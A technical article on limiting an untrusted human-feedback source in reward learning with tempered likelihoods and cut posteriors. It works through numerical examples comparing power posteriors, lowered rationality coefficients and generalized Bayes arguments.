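# Tempered likelihoods and cut posteriors for limiting an untrusted feedback source in reward learning

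## Learning one reward from several feedback sources, and what a wrong model of one source does

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their feedback, instead of following a goal that a programmer wrote down. The system infers a reward function, which gives each possible behaviour a number, higher for better. People can give feedback in many ways, such as showing a robot how to do a task, picking the better of two attempts, or pushing the robot's arm aside when it comes too near a glass. A learner that uses several such sources needs a model of how each kind of feedback depends on what the person wants, and some of those models will be wrong. Tempering and cutting are two techniques from Bayesian statistics that limit the effect of a wrong model. Tempering weakens the influence of a source whose model is in doubt. Cutting stops that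 source from informing the reward, while still letting it inform other quantities.

The reward parameters, θ, are the unknown numbers that define the reward function. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version in which the reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation, such as closeness to a hazard, and θ is the list of weights. Every feedback source should give information about the same θ.

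### From feedback to likelihoods

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines demonstrations, comparisons and corrections roughly as follows. In a demonstration, a person gives an example of good behaviour. In a comparison, she picks the better of two trajectories, where a trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one attempt. In a correction, she improves one of the robot's imperfect trajectories.

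Corrections were a late addition to the feedback sources used in reward learning. According to *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), most early work let a person's push change only the robot's path. Bajcsy and co-workers then began to treat the push as evidence about the reward. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) extends this idea to people who move objects in the robot's environment rather than the robot itself.

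Jeon and colleagues also supplied the model that puts all these kinds of feedback on one footing. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice, and they need two ingredients to interpret it: the set C of options from which the person chose, and a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour. The person then picks option c with probability

P(c | θ) = exp(β · r(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′; θ)),

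where the sum runs over every option c′ in C, and r(c; θ) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for. This is the Boltzmann, or noisy-choice, model. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit she always picks the best option.

With only two options, A and B, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r(A; θ) − r(B; θ)])).

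If A is better by one unit of reward, a person with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time.

A comparison fits this form directly. For a demonstration, Jeon and colleagues take the options to be all the trajectories the person could have shown. But when outcomes depend partly on chance, nobody can choose a whole trajectory in advance. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) therefore scores a demonstration one action at a time, treating each action as a noisy choice based on the reward it leads to. For a correction, the options are all the pushes the person could have given, and the translation rule spreads a push at one moment smoothly over the rest of the path. Larian and colleagues more simply treat a correction as a Bradley–Terry comparison in which the improved trajectory was preferred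 to the original. They likewise treat an emergency stop as a preference for halting over carrying on.

A weakness of this approach, which Jeon and colleagues point out, is that nobody observes the set of options in demonstrations and corrections, so the learner has to assume one and may get it wrong.

### Multiplying the sources

Once the feedback is in, the learner holds it fixed and treats the same formula as a function of θ. That function is the likelihood. Suppose the learner has data D1 from a source whose model it trusts and data D2 from a source whose model it doubts. Bayes' rule for the two together is

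p(θ | D1, D2) ∝ p(θ) · p(D1 | θ) · p(D2 | θ).

Here p(θ) is the prior, the learner's distribution over θ before any feedback, and the left side is the posterior, its distribution afterwards. The multiplication relies on the assumption that the two sources err independently given θ.

In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) used this product to learn a reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. They consider it an advantage that the data and the feedback models determine how much each source weighs, so nobody has to set the weights by hand. This works well when the models are right. In a grid world with a cliff, the reward inferred from all four types led to behaviour that scored 100, on a scale where 0 is random action and 100 is behaviour trained on the true reward. The best single type scored 84.

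Multiplying the likelihoods is convenient, but it gives each source influence in proportion to how sharp its likelihood is, and much of that sharpness comes from the learner's assumptions about the source. A model that overstates how reliable people are gives their feedback extra weight, and no step of the calculation tests whether that weight is justified.

### How the model of a source goes wrong

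β is the easiest part of a feedback model to get wrong, and Ghosal and colleagues show that guessing too high is worse than guessing too low. When a person picks an inferior option by mistake, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. The posterior also concentrates on fewer reward functions, because the learner treats mistakes as evidence. A β that is too low only leaves the learner more uncertain than necessary. In their simulations, a default of β = 1 did much worse than a fitted value when the feedback was very noisy. Fitting β helped even when the errors were systematic, so a noise parameter can compensate for some bias.

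A single β may also be too crude. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) replaces it with a vector of coefficients to model people who attend to some features of a task and neglect others while demonstrating it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raises a related problem for the method in its title (RLHF), which trains systems such as language models on human comparisons. The usual preference model assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism, but often they do not. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AI Deceives You* that past analyses of RLHF also assumed that the person observes the whole environment. Someone who watches a robot through one camera can judge only what the camera shows.

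False beliefs about how the world works can also lead people to mislead the learner, even when they see everything and choose carefully. Someone who thinks a path is slippery will steer a robot away from the path's edge. If the learner assumes she knows the ground is firm, it will most likely infer that she dislikes edges. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) described this problem, but it was still largely an assumption that real people's feedback behaves this way. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) tested that assumption in a randomised trial.

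Shaheen and colleagues asked 211 participants, nearly all from Arizona State University, to help plan routes for a cartoon elf to reach a cookie across maps full of holes. Everyone had the same goal, but each participant was randomly shown ground drawn as either dry grass or ice. They then read a notice, also assigned at random, that described the tiles as either stable or extremely slippery and sloping towards the cliffs. The elf never walked any of the routes, so participants couldn't find out by watching whether the ground was slippery. Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route along the edge, then gave three kinds of feedback: they chose between two routes, dragged points on a proposed route to correct it, and placed obstacles that halted the elf and forced a new plan, a version of an off switch. The researchers scored the feedback by how close it came to the best routes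 for slippery ground and how far it was from the best routes for firm ground.

The notices shifted feedback by about one standard deviation in both groups, although participants' goal had not changed. Part of this effect came through perceived danger, which differed between the two notices by 1.33 standard deviations in the grass group and 0.92 in the ice group. That part was 0.59 standard deviations on grass (95% interval 0.29 to 0.92) and 0.33 on ice (0.15 to 0.55). The remaining effect, 0.48 on grass and 0.66 on ice, was not explained by the danger ratings. Perhaps some participants simply did what the notice seemed to recommend, although the researchers had tried to prevent this by describing the ground and never telling anyone which path to take. Or perhaps a single five-point rating is too crude to capture the whole change in belief.

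The effect did not differ detectably between the three kinds of feedback, though a sample of this size could easily miss a small difference. So a learner probably cannot avoid the problem by asking for corrections instead of comparisons. Two kinds of feedback from the same mistaken person will also err together, so multiplying their likelihoods wrongly assumes that they are independent. The trial tested only drastic beliefs that the experimenters had planted, and nobody fitted a reward function to the feedback. It therefore did not show that the shifted feedback leads to a wrong reward, though the noisy-choice formula strongly suggests that it would.

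### A small example with two sources

The elf example can be reduced to a single number, θ, which measures how much people dislike a robot's walking along an edge for its own sake, apart from any risk of a fall. In this example they don't mind at all, so the true θ is 0. The learner starts with a flat prior. The trusted source is comparisons by people who know the ground is firm. Taken alone, it gives an estimate for θ of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The suspect source is corrections by people who may believe the ground is slippery. Under a model that assumes they know it is firm, this source gives an estimate of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both likelihoods are normal here, which is a fair approximation to noisy-choice likelihoods when there are many answers.

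Two normal curves multiply into a third. Each counts in proportion to its precision, which is one over the square of its standard deviation: 25 for the trusted source and 100 for the suspect one. Hence

mean = (25 · 0 + 100 · 1) / 125 = 0.8,

standard deviation = 1 / √125 ≈ 0.089.

The learner's 95% interval runs from 0.62 to 0.98, and the truth lies nine standard deviations from the centre. It is confident and wrong.

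The two sources' estimates differ by 1, about four and a half times the standard deviation expected for that difference if both models were right. The posterior does not show this disagreement. It would be exactly the same curve if both estimates had been 0.8. A learner that compared the sources before multiplying their likelihoods would detect the conflict, but it still would not know which source was at fault.

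### Why more data does not remove the error

*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) defines a model as misspecified when no value of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. By this definition, the model of the suspect source is well specified when that source is taken alone, because people who really disliked edges (θ = 1) and knew that the ground was firm would give exactly these corrections. The model fits D2 perfectly at the wrong value of θ, so a learner with no other source could not detect the error. The misspecification appears only when both sources must share one θ, since no single value produces comparisons centred on 0 and corrections centred on 1.

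When no value of the parameter θ makes the model match the process that generated the data, the posterior concentrates on the value that comes closest. Closeness is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the data's true probability to its probability under the model, averaged over data from the true process. The θ that minimizes this divergence is called the pseudo-true value. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), Berk was the first to investigate, in 1966, how posteriors behave under a wrong model as data accumulate. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that, under regularity conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution that concentrates at the pseudo-true value.

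In the example, collecting more data reduces the bias only if it raises the trusted source's share of the answers. Suppose each answer has noise with a standard deviation of 1, and there are n1 = 25 comparisons from the trusted source and n2 = 100 corrections from the suspect one. At that ratio, the pseudo-true value is the θ that minimises 25θ² + 100(θ − 1)², which is 0.8. Collecting four times as much from both sources leaves the posterior mean at 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.045. Collecting four times as many corrections and no more comparisons raises the mean to 0.94. Jewson contrasts this with a bad prior, whose influence fades as the sample grows, whereas a bad likelihood enters again with every new observation. With 2,500 comparisons and the original 100 corrections, the mean drops to 0.04, but if that much trusted feedback were easy to collect, there would be little reason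 to use the suspect source.

Kleijn and van der Vaart warn that a 95% posterior interval may cover even the pseudo-true value far more or far less often than 95% of the time. In their example, a model assumes a standard deviation of 1 for each observation when the real one is larger, which makes the interval too narrow. In the running example, the learner has the noise right, so its interval is good for 0.8 but no use for estimating θ.

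The pseudo-true value also depends on which situations the data cover. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how this affects RLHF. The reward function that best fits the behaviour in the original comparisons may not best fit the behaviour the system produces later in training, so RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

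The harm one wrong model does in practice depends on whether the other sources can outweigh it. Baur and colleagues corrupted their four types of feedback one at a time in two grid worlds, while the learner went on assuming the original noise settings. With faulty comparisons, ratings or stops, the combined learner kept at least 90% of its performance. With faulty demonstrations it kept 38% in one world and 50% in the other, although it had only one demonstration, against 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. Larian and colleagues' results suggest a reason. With a budget of five queries, demonstrations narrowed down the reward more than any other type of feedback, because each one imposes many constraints where a comparison imposes one. A source that informative does a lot of harm when its model is wrong. The corruptions that Baur and colleagues tried were mostly extra noise, and they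 left the systematic biases of real people to future work. In the running example, the corrections are biased and have four times the precision of the comparisons, so no other source can outweigh them.

That learner has four options. It can ignore the corrections and fall back on an estimate of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is right but discards four fifths of the data. It can temper the corrections, treating D2 as if it held less information than the model implies. It can cut them, learning θ from the comparisons alone and using the corrections only to learn about something else, such as how far the people who give them lean away from edges. Or it can model the bias, adding a parameter b for that lean and inferring b and θ together. Modelling the bias is the best option if the model of it is good, but that requires someone to know roughly what form the mistake takes, and there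 is usually reason to doubt a source long before anyone can say what is wrong with it.

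## Raising the suspect source's likelihood to a power

Tempering does not require anyone to know what is wrong with the suspect source. The learner raises that source's likelihood to a power η, the tempering weight, and otherwise applies Bayes' rule as before:

p_η(θ | D1, D2) ∝ p(θ) · p(D1 | θ) · p(D2 | θ)^η, with η between 0 and 1.

This distribution is the two-source power posterior. Setting η = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and η = 0 removes the suspect source. *Combining experimental and observational data through a power likelihood* (2023) compares η to a dial on the influence of one source relative to the other. In that paper, the trusted source is an experiment, and the suspect source is observational data whose model is wrong because it leaves out an unmeasured factor. Carmona and Nicholls (2020), in *Semi-Modular Inference*, write the same posterior for a suspect module with its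 own parameters b. They raise p(D2 | θ, b) to the power η, and the learner infers b along with θ.

Medical statisticians have used the same method since 2000, when Ibrahim and Chen proposed the power prior for adding data from past trials to a new one. The analyst raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1 and uses the result as the prior for the new data (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026, *From priors to performance*). Multiplying that prior by the likelihood of the new trial gives the two-source power posterior, with the old trial as D2. When there are several old trials, each can have its own power. A reward learner could likewise use a separate power for each kind of feedback when some are less trusted than others.

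### How many answers a tempered source is worth

If the n2 suspect answers are independent, their log-likelihood is a sum of n2 terms, and tempering multiplies each term by η. At η = 0.1, ten identical answers shift the posterior as much as one untempered answer would. The suspect source therefore counts as about η·n2 answers, which statisticians call its effective sample size. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* explains that raising the likelihood of an outside study of n0 patients to the power a0 in effect adds a0 × n0 patients to the trial.

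Tempering is still better than discarding nine tenths of the data. Suppose the learner in the running example kept 10 of its 100 corrections at full weight. Their average would vary from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 0.32. Using all 100 corrections at η = 0.1 gives an equally wide likelihood, but its centre has a standard deviation of only 0.1. In *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, Reznik (2026) proved more generally that, under standard regularity conditions, discounting the whole data set predicts new data better than using a subset of the same effective size at full weight.

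The precision of the corrections was 100 and that of the comparisons 25. Tempering reduces the first figure to 100η, so

mean = 100η / (25 + 100η), standard deviation = 1 / √(25 + 100η).

At η = 0.1, the mean is 0.286 and the standard deviation is 0.169. The mean is still too high, since the true θ is 0, but the 95% interval now runs from −0.05 to 0.62. The interval includes 0 for any η below about 0.12. At η = 0.01, the mean is 0.038 and the standard deviation is 0.196, close to the values of 0 and 0.2 that result from ignoring the corrections.

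This protection depends on the sample sizes, because a fixed η reduces the weight of each correction but does not limit the suspect source's total influence. If the learner keeps η = 0.1 and collects 10,000 corrections, they count as 1,000 answers against 25 comparisons, and the mean rises to 0.98. Collecting more data from both sources does not help either. With four times as much from each, the mean stays at 0.286 but the standard deviation halves, and the interval narrows to 0.12 to 0.45, which excludes the true value.

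In Reznik's analysis, the best power shrinks as the suspect sample grows, so the sample never counts for more than a fixed number of answers. That cap depends only on how far apart the two sources are. In the running example it is one correction, however many the learner has, and for 100 corrections the best η is 1/101. Using a large incompatible source at full weight is much worse than leaving it out. Calculating the best power requires knowing the size of the bias, which the learner doesn't know.

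### Why the estimate moves as well as the width

With only one source, tempering mostly changes how confident the learner is, because raising a likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 flattens it without moving its peak. If the learner uses only the corrections and a flat prior, setting η = 0.1 raises the posterior's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.32 but leaves its centre at 1.

A prior that is not flat changes this, because weakening the data strengthens the prior relative to it. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where the effect is large. A wavy curve with more coefficients than data points was fitted to 50 observations whose true average was zero everywhere. Half of the observations had noise and half had none, but the model assumed equal noise throughout. The ordinary posterior followed the noise. With η = 0.25,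 the prior, which favoured small coefficients, had enough influence to keep the fit close to the flat line. The shift would be slight with few parameters, plenty of data and a vague prior.

When there are two sources, the trusted one provides the prior for the suspect one, and this prior is usually quite informative. The learner can update on the comparisons first and use the result, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, as its prior for the corrections. Lowering η then moves the estimate from 0.8 towards 0 and widens the posterior.

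The power must therefore apply only to the suspect source's likelihood. *Tempering the Bayes Filter towards Improved Model-Based Estimation* (van Zutphen, Herceg and colleagues, 2025), a paper on tracking the hidden state of a system, distinguishes tempering the likelihood from tempering the full posterior and notes that the literature often conflates the two. Raising the whole posterior of the running example to the power 0.1 would leave the mean at 0.8 and increase the standard deviation to 0.28. The learner would be less sure of the same wrong answer, and the truth would still lie outside its 95% interval. Tempering both sources' likelihoods by the same η has the same effect here because the prior is flat.

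### Why lowering β is not the same as tempering

Lowering the rationality coefficient β, which reward learning already uses, seems like a natural way to discount a suspect source, but it also changes what the remaining evidence means. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) set β separately for each comparison. A language model estimates the probability that a cognitive bias lies behind each human choice, and a smooth threshold function turns that probability into a β near 1 for choices that look sound and near 0 for choices that look biased. They describe the method as downweighting unreliable comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model makes it easy to work out how a lower β also changes the meaning of the evidence.

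Suppose people compare the same two options n times and pick A k times. Write d for the reward difference r(A) − r(B), and σ(x) for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The log-likelihood is

ℓ(d) = k · log σ(βd) + (n − k) · log σ(−βd),

and its slope is β · [k − n · σ(βd)]. The slope is zero where the model's probability of picking A equals the observed share k/n, so the source's own best estimate is

d̂ = (1/β) · log(k / (n − k)).

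The curvature of ℓ at that point, with its sign reversed, is the information:

I = n · β² · (k/n) · (1 − k/n).

The standard error of d̂ is 1/√I.

Tempering multiplies ℓ by η. The slope is still zero at d̂, so the best estimate stays the same, and the information becomes η·I. Replacing β by cβ, with c below 1, instead changes the best estimate to d̂/c, which is larger, and at the same choice frequencies the information becomes c²·I.

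Suppose that β = 1 and that people picked A in 80 of 100 comparisons in the suspect source and 50 of 100 in the trusted source. Halving β and tempering with η = 0.25 each cut the suspect source's information to a quarter, so the source on its own has the same standard error either way, but the joint estimates are quite different.

| Treatment of the suspect source | Its own estimate of d | Its own standard error | Joint estimate of d | Approximate joint 95% interval |
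|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 1.39 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.33 to 0.91 |
| Tempered, η = 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.24 | −0.11 to 0.59 |
| β halved | 2.77 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.13 to 0.85 |

Under tempering, the suspect source's 80 and 20 choices count as 20 and 5. Adding the trusted source's 50 and 50 gives 70 choices of A in 125, so the joint estimate is log(70/55), or 0.24. For the halved β, the joint estimate is the d at which the two sources' log-likelihood slopes cancel. If the trusted source is right and the true difference is zero, only the tempered interval contains it. Tempering would give a joint estimate as high as 0.49 only with a mild discount, with η at about two thirds.

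Halving β does so little because it models people as picking the worse option by accident more often. To explain why they still pick A 80% of the time, the inferred difference between A and B has to double. The larger estimate offsets most of the lost precision and keeps d̂ 5.5 standard errors from zero, so the source's data favor A as strongly as before. Tempering reduces that distance to 2.8 standard errors.

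When the trusted source supplies less data, lowering β can be worse than not discounting the suspect source at all. Suppose the trusted source supplied only 10 comparisons, split evenly. The joint estimate would then be 1.22 at full weight and 0.92 with η = 0.25, but halving β would raise it to 1.94, further from the truth.

A similar reversal occurs when a developer trains a reward model in small steps, because the size of each step depends on the slope. At d = 0, a comparison with β = 0.5 has half the slope of an ordinary one, so early in training it behaves like a comparison with half the weight. The ordinary comparison's slope falls faster as d grows, and once the model scores the chosen response more than about 1.76 above the rejected one, the comparison with β = 0.5 has the steeper slope and so a larger effect on each step. A comparison tempered with η = 0.5 has half the slope of an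 ordinary one at every d.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) points out that multiplying every reward by a constant and dividing β by the same constant leaves the Bradley–Terry likelihood unchanged. For the same reason, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), nobody can estimate β from choices without a known reward function to calibrate it. With one source and a flat prior, lowering β therefore only stretches the scale of the inferred rewards and leaves their order unchanged. When a trusted source fixes the scale, lowering only the suspect source's β stretches its estimate relative to the trusted source's.

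If a source's errors come from random carelessness that someone can measure, the learner should correct β and use tempering only for doubts that nobody can turn into a better model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of a pair of trajectories that people label correctly 90% of the time. If β halves, they label the same pair correctly only 75% of the time. A learner that knows about the extra noise can recover the original reward difference of 2.2 from the 75%. A learner that keeps the old β will estimate 1.1 from that source, whatever the tempering weight.

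### When β does act as a power

The general noisy-choice formula shows where the two discounts part. Write Z(β) for its denominator. Raising the probability to the power η gives

exp(ηβ · r(c)) / Z(β)^η,

while replacing β by ηβ gives

exp(ηβ · r(c)) / Z(ηβ).

The two expressions differ only in their denominators, so lowering β is equivalent to applying a tempering weight in any method that leaves out the denominator.

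DemPref, which Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, is such a method. It learns a rough reward from demonstrations and then refines it with comparisons. Its update omits the denominator of the demonstration likelihood, which would sum over every trajectory the person could have shown. Palan and colleagues describe the demonstration β as the level of the person's suboptimality, but in their update it works exactly like a power. In a later version, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, set β to 0.02 by default, while the implied value for comparisons is 1. Without the denominator, the log-likelihood of a demonstration is linear in the reward weights, so it always favours more extreme weights, and only the method's cap on their overall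 size stops them from growing.

Bıyık and colleagues also encountered the problem with fixed discounts. In simulations, they gave the learner zero, one or three demonstrations and then asked for 25 comparisons. One demonstration sped up learning in all three of their tasks. But in a task with a Fetch robot arm, three demonstrations did worse than one, though still better than none. They attributed this to the poor quality of the demonstrations in that task, because extra demonstrations concentrated the learner's initial beliefs further from the true reward. The discount stayed at 0.02 when the number of demonstrations tripled, just as η stays fixed while n2 grows in the running example.

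Other papers attach words like "trust" and "weight" to different quantities again. The trust parameter in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) multiplies the reward difference inside σ, so it is a β for each annotator, and it may be negative for people who systematically report the opposite of what is better. No tempering weight between 0 and 1 can reverse an answer in this way. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which concerns training models on comparisons, the weight w is the probability that a label is the right way round. The probability of the recorded choice is then

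w · σ(d) + (1 − w) · σ(−d).

In a label-flipping model, a weight of 0.5 makes the answer worthless, whereas η = 0.5 keeps half of its information. Assuming that some labels are flipped also raises the estimated reward difference, much as a lower β does. If one label in ten is flipped, 80 choices out of 100 imply a difference of 1.95 instead of 1.39. Anyone who uses a weight recommended in one of these papers should first check where it enters the likelihood.

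### Three propositions about a wrong β

Ghosal and colleagues support their warning against guessing β too high with three propositions. Each concerns feedback of a single type, which the learner interprets with an assumed coefficient β̂, so the propositions may not justify discounting doubtful feedback in general.

According to the first, if the person always chooses the best option, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for every β̂. The published proof omits the denominator of the choice formula, and the claim fails without a further condition. Suppose the only candidates are d = 1 and d = 2, and the true one is d = 1. A perfect chooser picks A. With β̂ = 1, that choice has probability 0.73 under the true candidate and 0.88 under the false one, so the false one fits better. A weaker statement holds for every β̂: under the true reward, a best choice has probability at least one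 over the number of options.

The second proposition is that the entropy of the posterior, a measure of how spread out it is, falls as β̂ rises. The proof compares the extremes. At β̂ = 0 a uniform prior stays uniform, and as β̂ grows without limit, the posterior rules out every reward function except those under which the person's choice was the best available.

The third concerns mistakes. If the person picks an option worse than the best one by g units of true reward, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−β̂ · g). When g = 1, this bound is 0.37 at β̂ = 1 and 0.05 at β̂ = 3.

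Much of this carries over to tempering. Raising the third bound to the power η gives exp(−ηβ̂ · g), so a mistake counts against the true reward only η times as much on the log scale. The second proposition holds in a stronger form. With one source and a uniform prior over a finite set of reward functions, the derivative of entropy with respect to η is −η times the variance of the log-likelihood, so confidence never falls as η rises. As for the first proposition, tempering doesn't change a source's maximum-likelihood estimate, whether the person chooses well or badly, so it can't correct that estimate if it is wrong.

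The advice to guess β low does not carry over when there is a second source. With only one source, a β̂ that is too low mainly stretches the reward scale, and multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change which behaviour is best. Ghosal and colleagues measured the reward lost by acting on the inferred reward function, so stretching alone would not have worsened their results. Stretching matters once a trusted source is included. With the 10 trusted comparisons, halving β raised the joint estimate from 1.22 to 1.94.

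The propositions also assume that the learner's problem is people occasionally choosing badly. In the running example, the people who believe that the ground is slippery choose sensibly given that belief, and nearly all of them favor the same choice. Lowering β would move the estimate based on their corrections even further from 0. Tempering would leave that estimate at 1, and the comparisons would have to bring the joint estimate down, so how well tempering works depends on how much trusted data the learner has.

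## Why a weighted update can be justified, and when a different loss works better

Bayes' rule alone does not justify tempering, because it multiplies the prior by the probability of the data, and a likelihood raised to a power is usually not a probability. In a Bradley–Terry comparison, the probabilities of the two answers must add to 1. At η = 0.5 and β = 1, the tempered values add to 1.41 if the options are equally good and to 1.19 if they differ by three units of reward. Dividing by the sum would restore a probability, but the sum depends on θ, so the division would change the update. Statisticians have justified the weight in two main ways, by treating the posterior as the solution to an optimisation problem and by conditioning on a broader event than observing the exact data.

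### The posterior as a trade-off

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, start from a loss l(θ, x), which measures how badly a parameter value θ fits the data x. Among all distributions ν over θ, they choose the one that minimises

∫ l(θ, x) ν(dθ) + KL(ν ‖ p),

where p is the prior. The first term is the average loss under ν. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ν from the prior, which grows as ν moves away from it. The minimiser is

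ν̂(θ) ∝ p(θ) · exp(−l(θ, x)).

If Z is the constant that makes the right side integrate to 1, the quantity to be minimised equals KL(ν ‖ ν̂) − log Z. The KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same, so ν̂ is the minimiser. Updating a prior in this way is called generalized Bayes.

If the loss is −log p(x | θ), the result is ordinary Bayes. For two sources, the learner can use a weighted log loss,

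l(θ) = −log p(D1 | θ) − η · log p(D2 | θ),

and exponentiating its negative gives exactly the two-source power posterior. (A different loss gives the cut posterior, which the next section describes.) In the running example, the result of the comparisons can again serve as the prior. For a normal ν with mean m, the terms that depend on m are 50η(m − 1)² from the corrections and 12.5m² from the prior. At η = 0.1 their sum is smallest at m = 0.286, as before.

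This argument applies once a loss has been chosen. It shows how to update beliefs about the θ that minimises the expected loss. In the running example, that θ is a compromise between the comparisons and the biased corrections. How close this compromise is to the true reward depends on η, which the argument doesn't determine.

*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (Wang and Yang, 2026) uses the same optimisation for a different purpose, which is to bound the average loss that a posterior will incur on new data without assuming that the model is correct. These bounds require the new data to come from the same process as the old, so a good bound for the corrections would mean that the learner predicts future corrections well, including their bias.

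### Updating in batches

Bissiri and colleagues also require that updating on x1 and then on x2 give the same distribution as updating once on the sum of the two losses. They prove that, to meet this coherence requirement, the penalty must be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, at least within a broad class of divergences.

Weights fixed in advance for each source pass this test. If every comparison has weight 1 and every correction has weight 0.1, the final posterior contains the same factors however the learner divides the data. A weight that the learner recomputes for each batch can fail. Suppose it gives each new batch of n corrections a weight of 10/(10 + n) and uses the current posterior as the next prior. The same 100 corrections then lead to very different estimates:

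| How the corrections arrive | Weight of each | Corrections they count as | Joint mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 together | 0.09 | 9.1 | 0.27 |
| Two batches of 50 | 0.17 | 16.7 | 0.40 |
| Ten batches of 10 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.67 |
| One at a time | 0.91 | 90.9 | 0.78 |

When a learner revises its weight, it can avoid this by returning to the original prior and applying the new weight to all the corrections collected so far. It then has to keep the old data, or at least their untempered likelihood, because the current posterior alone is no longer enough for the update.

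### Whether the result is a belief

Bissiri and colleagues describe the output of their method as an updated belief, but McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) argue in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* that this is true only in special cases. They distinguish a belief posterior, which comes from conditioning on data under a joint probability model, from a decision posterior, which is a set of weights over parameter values chosen to perform well on a stated loss. Their main theorem is that generalized Bayes gives a belief posterior if and only if the exponentiated loss is a likelihood, up to a factor that depends only on the data.

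In the running example, raising a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 to the power 0.1 gives a curve proportional to a normal curve with a standard deviation of 3.16, and the constant of proportionality is the same for every θ. Tempering the corrections is therefore ordinary Bayes for a learner that believes each correction is much noisier. That belief would be odd, since the corrections visibly scatter with a standard deviation of 1.

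McAlinn and Takanashi propose checking whether the tempered values add up to the same total for every θ, and tempered Bradley–Terry comparisons fail this check. The check is slightly too strict because it ignores the data-only factor that their theorem allows, but no such factor makes the total constant here. When one option is far better, the likelier answer has a tempered value close to 1, so its factor must be 1. By symmetry, the other answer's factor must also be 1. The total for equally good options is then 1.41 at η = 0.5, instead of 1.

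For decision posteriors, McAlinn and Takanashi give their own derivation of generalized Bayes from four conditions on how a person ranks distributions over θ:

- The ranking is complete, consistent and continuous.
- Lower expected loss is better, other things being equal.
- Updating in batches gives the same result as updating all at once.
- If a problem splits into independent parts whose losses add, the best distribution splits in the same way.

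They also assume that the person trades expected loss against a penalty for leaving the prior, and that the penalty belongs to a standard family of divergences. Within that family, only the Kullback–Leibler divergence satisfies the condition about independent parts. They warn that the condition does little to justify that choice when a problem does not split into such parts, as with ranking losses and dependent time series. Reward learning problems often do not split either, because a comparison of two trajectories usually depends on all the reward weights at once. In those cases this argument leaves the penalty as a modelling choice, although the argument from batches still supports Kullback–Leibler.

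Treating a tempered posterior as a decision posterior has practical drawbacks. Its 95% interval contains 95% of the weight, which need not be a 95% degree of belief. The constant Z also no longer counts as evidence for or against a model, because adding to the loss a term that depends only on the data rescales Z but leaves the posterior unchanged. Two programmers with identical posteriors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which reward model the data support. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing models by how well they predict new data. Finally, a probability model no longer determines η, so the learner must calibrate it, which a later section covers.

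### Conditioning on data close to those observed

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, justify raising the likelihood to a power while still treating the posterior as a belief. They suppose that the model generated some ideal data and that the learner sees a slightly corrupted version. The learner should therefore condition only on the event that the ideal data had a distribution within some distance R of the observed one, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, rather than treat the observed data as ideal. Because R is unknown, they give it an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, so a large α means little tolerance for corruption.

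The result, which they call a coarsened posterior, is approximately the posterior with the likelihood raised to the power

α / (α + n).

Roughly, sampling noise contributes variance proportional to 1/n, and possible corruption adds variance proportional to 1/α. The combined precision is 1/(1/n + 1/α), the same as that of n answers each weighted by α/(α + n). This weight is close to 1 when n is small relative to α, and the total weight never exceeds that of α answers, however large n gets.

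They illustrate this with a fair coin whose results are corrupted so that 51% are recorded as heads. With enough tosses, the ordinary posterior probability that the coin is unfair approaches 1. To tolerate errors of about two percentage points, they set α = 1/(2 · 0.02²) = 1,250, and the coarsened posterior then favours a fair coin however many tosses there are. If 56% of the results are heads, which is well beyond the tolerance, the coarsened posterior comes to favour an unfair coin.

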